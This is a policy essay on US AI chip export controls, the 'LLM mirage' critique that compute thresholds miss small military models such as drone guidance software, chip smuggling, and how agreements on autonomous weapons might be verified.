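According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives companies based in China, or owned from there, more than 12 million points of "total processing performance". That is about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 points each. Data centres networked to work as one count together, and data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips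 sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, but it makes an exception for American companies. It formally repealed most of the diffusion framework.

This limit is very low for training a frontier model. If the Abilene site could finish the largest training run of 2025 in 100 days, 760 H100s would take about 90 years. The limit restricts running a headquarters system much less, since Maven probably needed between 600 and 2,900 H100s on its busiest days in the Iran war. China could also run such a system at home on Huawei chips.

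Several bills in Congress would tighten the limits. Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines, and give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules.

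Chow reported that month that Beijing had denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add all three to the final defence bill. Faisal reports that his approval was the last one needed. Congress had not yet voted on the combined text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

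### The argument of *The LLM Mirage*

Gupta and Reddie, two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, think that these rules protect the wrong boundary. Their "LLM mirage" is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it, so that restricting chips is enough to prevent misuse. (LLM stands for large language model.)

The belief that chip controls can limit military AI has been traced to research showing that language models improve fairly predictably as developers add data, parameters and computing power. Computing power became a convenient single measure of how advanced a model was. In 2020 the policy scholar Ben Buchanan argued that chips gave the United States a more lasting advantage than data did, because few places make them and governments can control their export.

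Regulators then used the same number to measure danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. His administration was worried about biological weapons and hacking, but the order covered models based on how many calculations were used to train them. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Training a weapon's software can take far less computation than that threshold. As a rough example, suppose engineers train a small detector on 10,000 pictures and show it each picture 300 times. If processing a picture once takes 10 billion calculations and training triples the work, the total is about 9 × 10¹⁶ calculations, roughly a billionth of the threshold. A single H100 could in theory do that in about a minute and a half, and an ordinary gaming computer could do it too.

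Gupta and Reddie offer two main examples of such software. The first is the small models that run on Jetson Orins and guide Ukrainian drones. By Gupta and Reddie's comparison with the H200, an Orin would score about 1,100 points on the Commerce Department's scale, while the main limit since 2023 has been 4,800. The second is Zhousidun, a Chinese data set of warship pictures whose name is Chinese for Aegis, the American radar and missile system. It is weaker evidence than the drones, because it shows an interest in finding those radars but not a weapon that can find them in bad weather or despite decoys.

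A limit on computing power can also be too broad, covering very large models that nobody is likely to use as weapons.

Gupta and Reddie also argue that Washington never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so officials could change the rules without showing that the danger had changed. They point out that the Commerce Department cited the diffusion framework's effects on industry and diplomacy when it dropped the framework, and that the H200 decision became a negotiation over revenue. They also think that rules based on infrastructure give too much influence to the few companies that own it. Poorer countries lose access to chips under quotas, while foreign companies sell those countries' governments surveillance software that needs no frontier model and attracts little scrutiny.

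One proposal would define weaponization by intent and effect. An AI system would count as weaponized if someone deliberately used it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in a conflict, or to make either substantially easier. It would also count if it could be used in these ways immediately or with minor changes, whatever its developer intended. A model that finds warships could qualify however small it is, while a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find tanks would not. This resembles the law of armed conflict, which requires governments to review the foreseeable effects of a new weapon, whatever it is made of.

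Tests would then replace the fixed limits. Each test would specify the data, the measure of success, the conditions and the hardware. For example, testers could measure how many vehicles a detector finds in aerial pictures that are degraded or taken under enemy jamming, and repeat the test on cheaper chips. A hacking test would measure how long a model takes to write a working attack on a deliberately flawed program. Chip makers would have to provide hardware for testing before getting an export licence, and companies with large proprietary data sets would have to provide samples.

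The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency, would design the tests, and a secure government-run research facility would host them. If a cluster of mid-range chips turned out to be enough for a dangerous task, the Commerce Department would have to update its limits.

Gupta and Reddie concede that testers could become a bottleneck and that companies could tune their products to the tests. A more basic problem is that a test can show that a dangerous system runs on a $999 chip, but it can't give the government a way to withhold that chip, which companies also buy for robots and cameras. The tests would also cover only companies that want an American licence, so a Russian drone maker would not submit its software.

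### Smuggling, from servers to edge chips

Controls on edge chips have not kept them out of Russia. American sanctions ban the sale of Jetsons to Russia, but Russian companies get them through middlemen. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported finding a Jetson Orin in the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for targets itself.

Such chips are easy to smuggle. A mid-sized Orin weighs about 180 grams with its board, so one small truck could carry 10,000 of them, weighing 1.8 tonnes. They would cost about $10 million at list price and be enough for a tenth of the long-range drones that Russia reportedly ordered for 2026. A seller in a third country can truthfully say that it supplies robot makers, and outsiders cannot tell where the chips went next.

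Smugglers also move data-centre chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed computers containing its chips were reaching China illegally, but said the company had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Data-centre chips are somewhat easier to trace because they work best in large groups. The 2,900 H100s in the higher estimate for Maven would need about 4 megawatts around the clock and a building with suitable cooling. Days before Huang spoke to the senators, Nvidia announced that many of its foreign cloud customers would have to install software that can track its chips for government audits. Such software works only if the customer keeps it running or someone notices when it stops.

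### What the controls have slowed

Defenders of the controls can accept everything Gupta and Reddie say about drones, because the controls are meant to limit frontier models, which matter more for hacking and research, and possibly for designing future weapons. On this view, the controls work if Chinese companies build such models later than they otherwise would.

Recent evidence suggests that chip controls might limit military AI. Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to reach a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With a one-year interval, its newest model would be six months old on average, compared with three now, assuming every release was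 fully up to date when it came out. A company short of chips might also release weaker models, so the lag could be larger.

A lead of a few months can matter in cyber operations. If American companies have a model that finds a certain kind of software flaw half a year before Chinese hackers do, software owners can use that time to fix it. A lead matters less in planning supply routes, which an older model can do nearly as well.

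However, Moonshot's figure is a forecast, and it describes a complete loss of access. The rule had been in force for only a week when the article appeared. The rule could still let Chinese companies rent some chips through small contracts or licences. Market signs are consistent with an early effect. The Business Times reports that the rental price of one advanced Nvidia chip fell 7 percent after the end of October, and that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

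The case of Z.AI, another Chinese developer, is harder to interpret. It planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the company blamed this partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The new chip rule did not cause that delay, but it could push the release into 2027.

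Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says performs as well as models three or four times that size. If this is true, it supports Gupta and Reddie's point that better methods can substitute for chips. They cite DeepSeek and Tencent as evidence.

Distillation makes those examples less clear, though. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that it could undercut the chip restrictions, because Chinese developers can build on American models. But if part of their efficiency came from those models, that efficiency may decline as American companies get better at blocking the practice. The chip rules would then have more effect than in 2024 and 2025. Nobody outside the companies knows how much each method contributed.

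There is much less evidence about how chip controls affect armies. The sources on Moonshot and Z.AI describe commercial models, and a delay in releasing one doesn't show that any Chinese military unit lost a capability. Chinese military writers complain more about missing combat data and poorly prepared officers than about chips, and chip restrictions do little to worsen those problems.

### Which controls would matter under each view of military advantage

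The table applies Sastry and colleagues' reasons for choosing chips to other things an army needs. The ratings are rough.

| Input | Can outsiders detect it? | Can a supplier withhold it? | Do few companies make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips | Usually, in large numbers | Mostly, despite smuggling and rental | Yes |
| Edge chips | No | Only partly | A few leading firms, with substitutes |
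| Drone motors and batteries | Only at the factories | Only partly, and mainly by China | No, but most are in China |
| Guidance software | No | Not once somebody has copied it | No |

If drone output decides wars, the relevant controls would cover motors, batteries, magnets and older chips. China is the main supplier of many of these, so it could restrict them far more effectively than the United States could. China banned sales of key drone components to Ukraine, yet Ukrainian output still rose to about 10 million drones a year. This is partly because the parts are used in such large quantities. Russia's planned 7.3 million FPV drones need about 29 million motors, and similar motors go into toys and camera drones worldwide.

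Restrictions on machine tools and specialised components would probably hurt missile production more than drone production, because one missing part can stop the assembly of a weapon as complex as a missile. But a state that expects a war decided by how many weapons each side can produce has more to gain from building its own motor and battery factories than from trying to keep motors from its rival. This applies particularly to the United States, whose approved military drones still contain Chinese parts.

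If onboard software decides, restrictions on edge chips could at most raise their price. At the arrival rates that CSIS reported, guidance for a $500 drone would be worth buying as long as the extra cost m satisfies

(500 + m) ÷ 0.75 < 500 ÷ 0.15

which means m can be as high as $2,000, nearly seven times the current price of a module. With CSIS's least favourable rates, the limit is $1,250. Smugglers would have to charge a very large premium before an army gave up guidance. On a long-range drone that costs $50,000, the price of the chip hardly matters. A real shortage would do more, because no price can put a chip on a drone if there are none to buy, but Russia has not faced one so far.

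In that case, it would probably be better to protect data, since engineers have to keep retraining the models. Armies can guard their own combat footage, choose which allies get it, and encrypt the software on drones that may fall into enemy hands. None of these measures would have prevented Zhousidun, because pictures of destroyers are easy to find.

If large-scale computing decides military advantage, chips are a good target for controls. China has plenty of electricity and engineers, and its shortage of advanced chips limits it most, so restricting electricity equipment would achieve little for now. In Clancy and Naugle's model, a government that runs short of something invests to close the gap, and the investment takes effect after a delay. Chip controls would then work for as long as that delay lasts. For China this may be several years, since Epoch forecasts that Huawei could stay far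 behind Nvidia through 2028.

The MATCH Act would try to lengthen the delay by restricting the machines that Chinese factories need, although negotiators softened the limits on servicing so that foreign companies could still service restricted machines in China with American permission. For the policy to work, the United States would also have to keep trained models from leaking, because running a stolen frontier model takes far fewer chips than training one.

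Successful controls could also make war more likely. If China's leaders expected the United States to gain a decisive lead in AI within a few years, they would have a declining state's reason to fight early. Allowing some chip sales, as with the H200, weakens that reason but gives up part of the lead. The argument holds only if large-scale computing would decide wars and Chinese leaders believe that it would.

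### What an agreement on autonomous weapons could verify

Governments could also try to limit autonomous weapons by agreement. Inspectors could count large drones, launch sites and perhaps drone factories. They could not easily verify a promise that drones will attack only with a person's approval, because an army can change the software quickly. A stricter agreement could ban drones from carrying any chip capable of picking targets, but the same chips help drones avoid trees and find their way home.

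Wreckage offers some evidence of whether a weapon was autonomous. A drone with no radio receiver and no cable can't be under a person's control after launch, so a treaty could ban certain weapons built that way and an opponent could check the remains. Such a ban would also cover ordinary guided missiles unless it were worded very carefully, and it would miss weapons that have a working radio but don't wait for an order to attack. An Orin chip in the debris is even weaker evidence, since it may only have steered the drone towards a target its pilot had chosen.

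An army could also log who approved each strike and publish a short digital fingerprint of the log the same day. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but anyone who later saw the log could check that nobody had altered it. After a disputed strike on a school, for example, inspectors could ask for that one log and compare it with the time and place of the attack. A missing log would itself be evidence of a breach.

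The logs would show when an officer approved a target, but not how carefully the officer looked at it. If one officer approved 300 targets in an hour, the times would show that each got 12 seconds on average. However, armies would have to agree to disclose some operational records, and an army at war has strong reasons to refuse. A soldier could also enter an approval for a strike that software had already chosen, and the fingerprint would preserve the false entry.

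In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is also hard to verify, because neither government can inspect the other's command system. It is still useful, because both sides would lose badly if a machine started a nuclear war by mistake, so each has its own reason to keep it.

Limits on very large training runs would be easier to verify than any of these promises. Inspectors could compare a country's declared chips with factory records and power use, much as Sastry and colleagues propose for a registry. Such an agreement could slow the development of frontier models, but a government could comply fully and still put guidance software on millions of drones.
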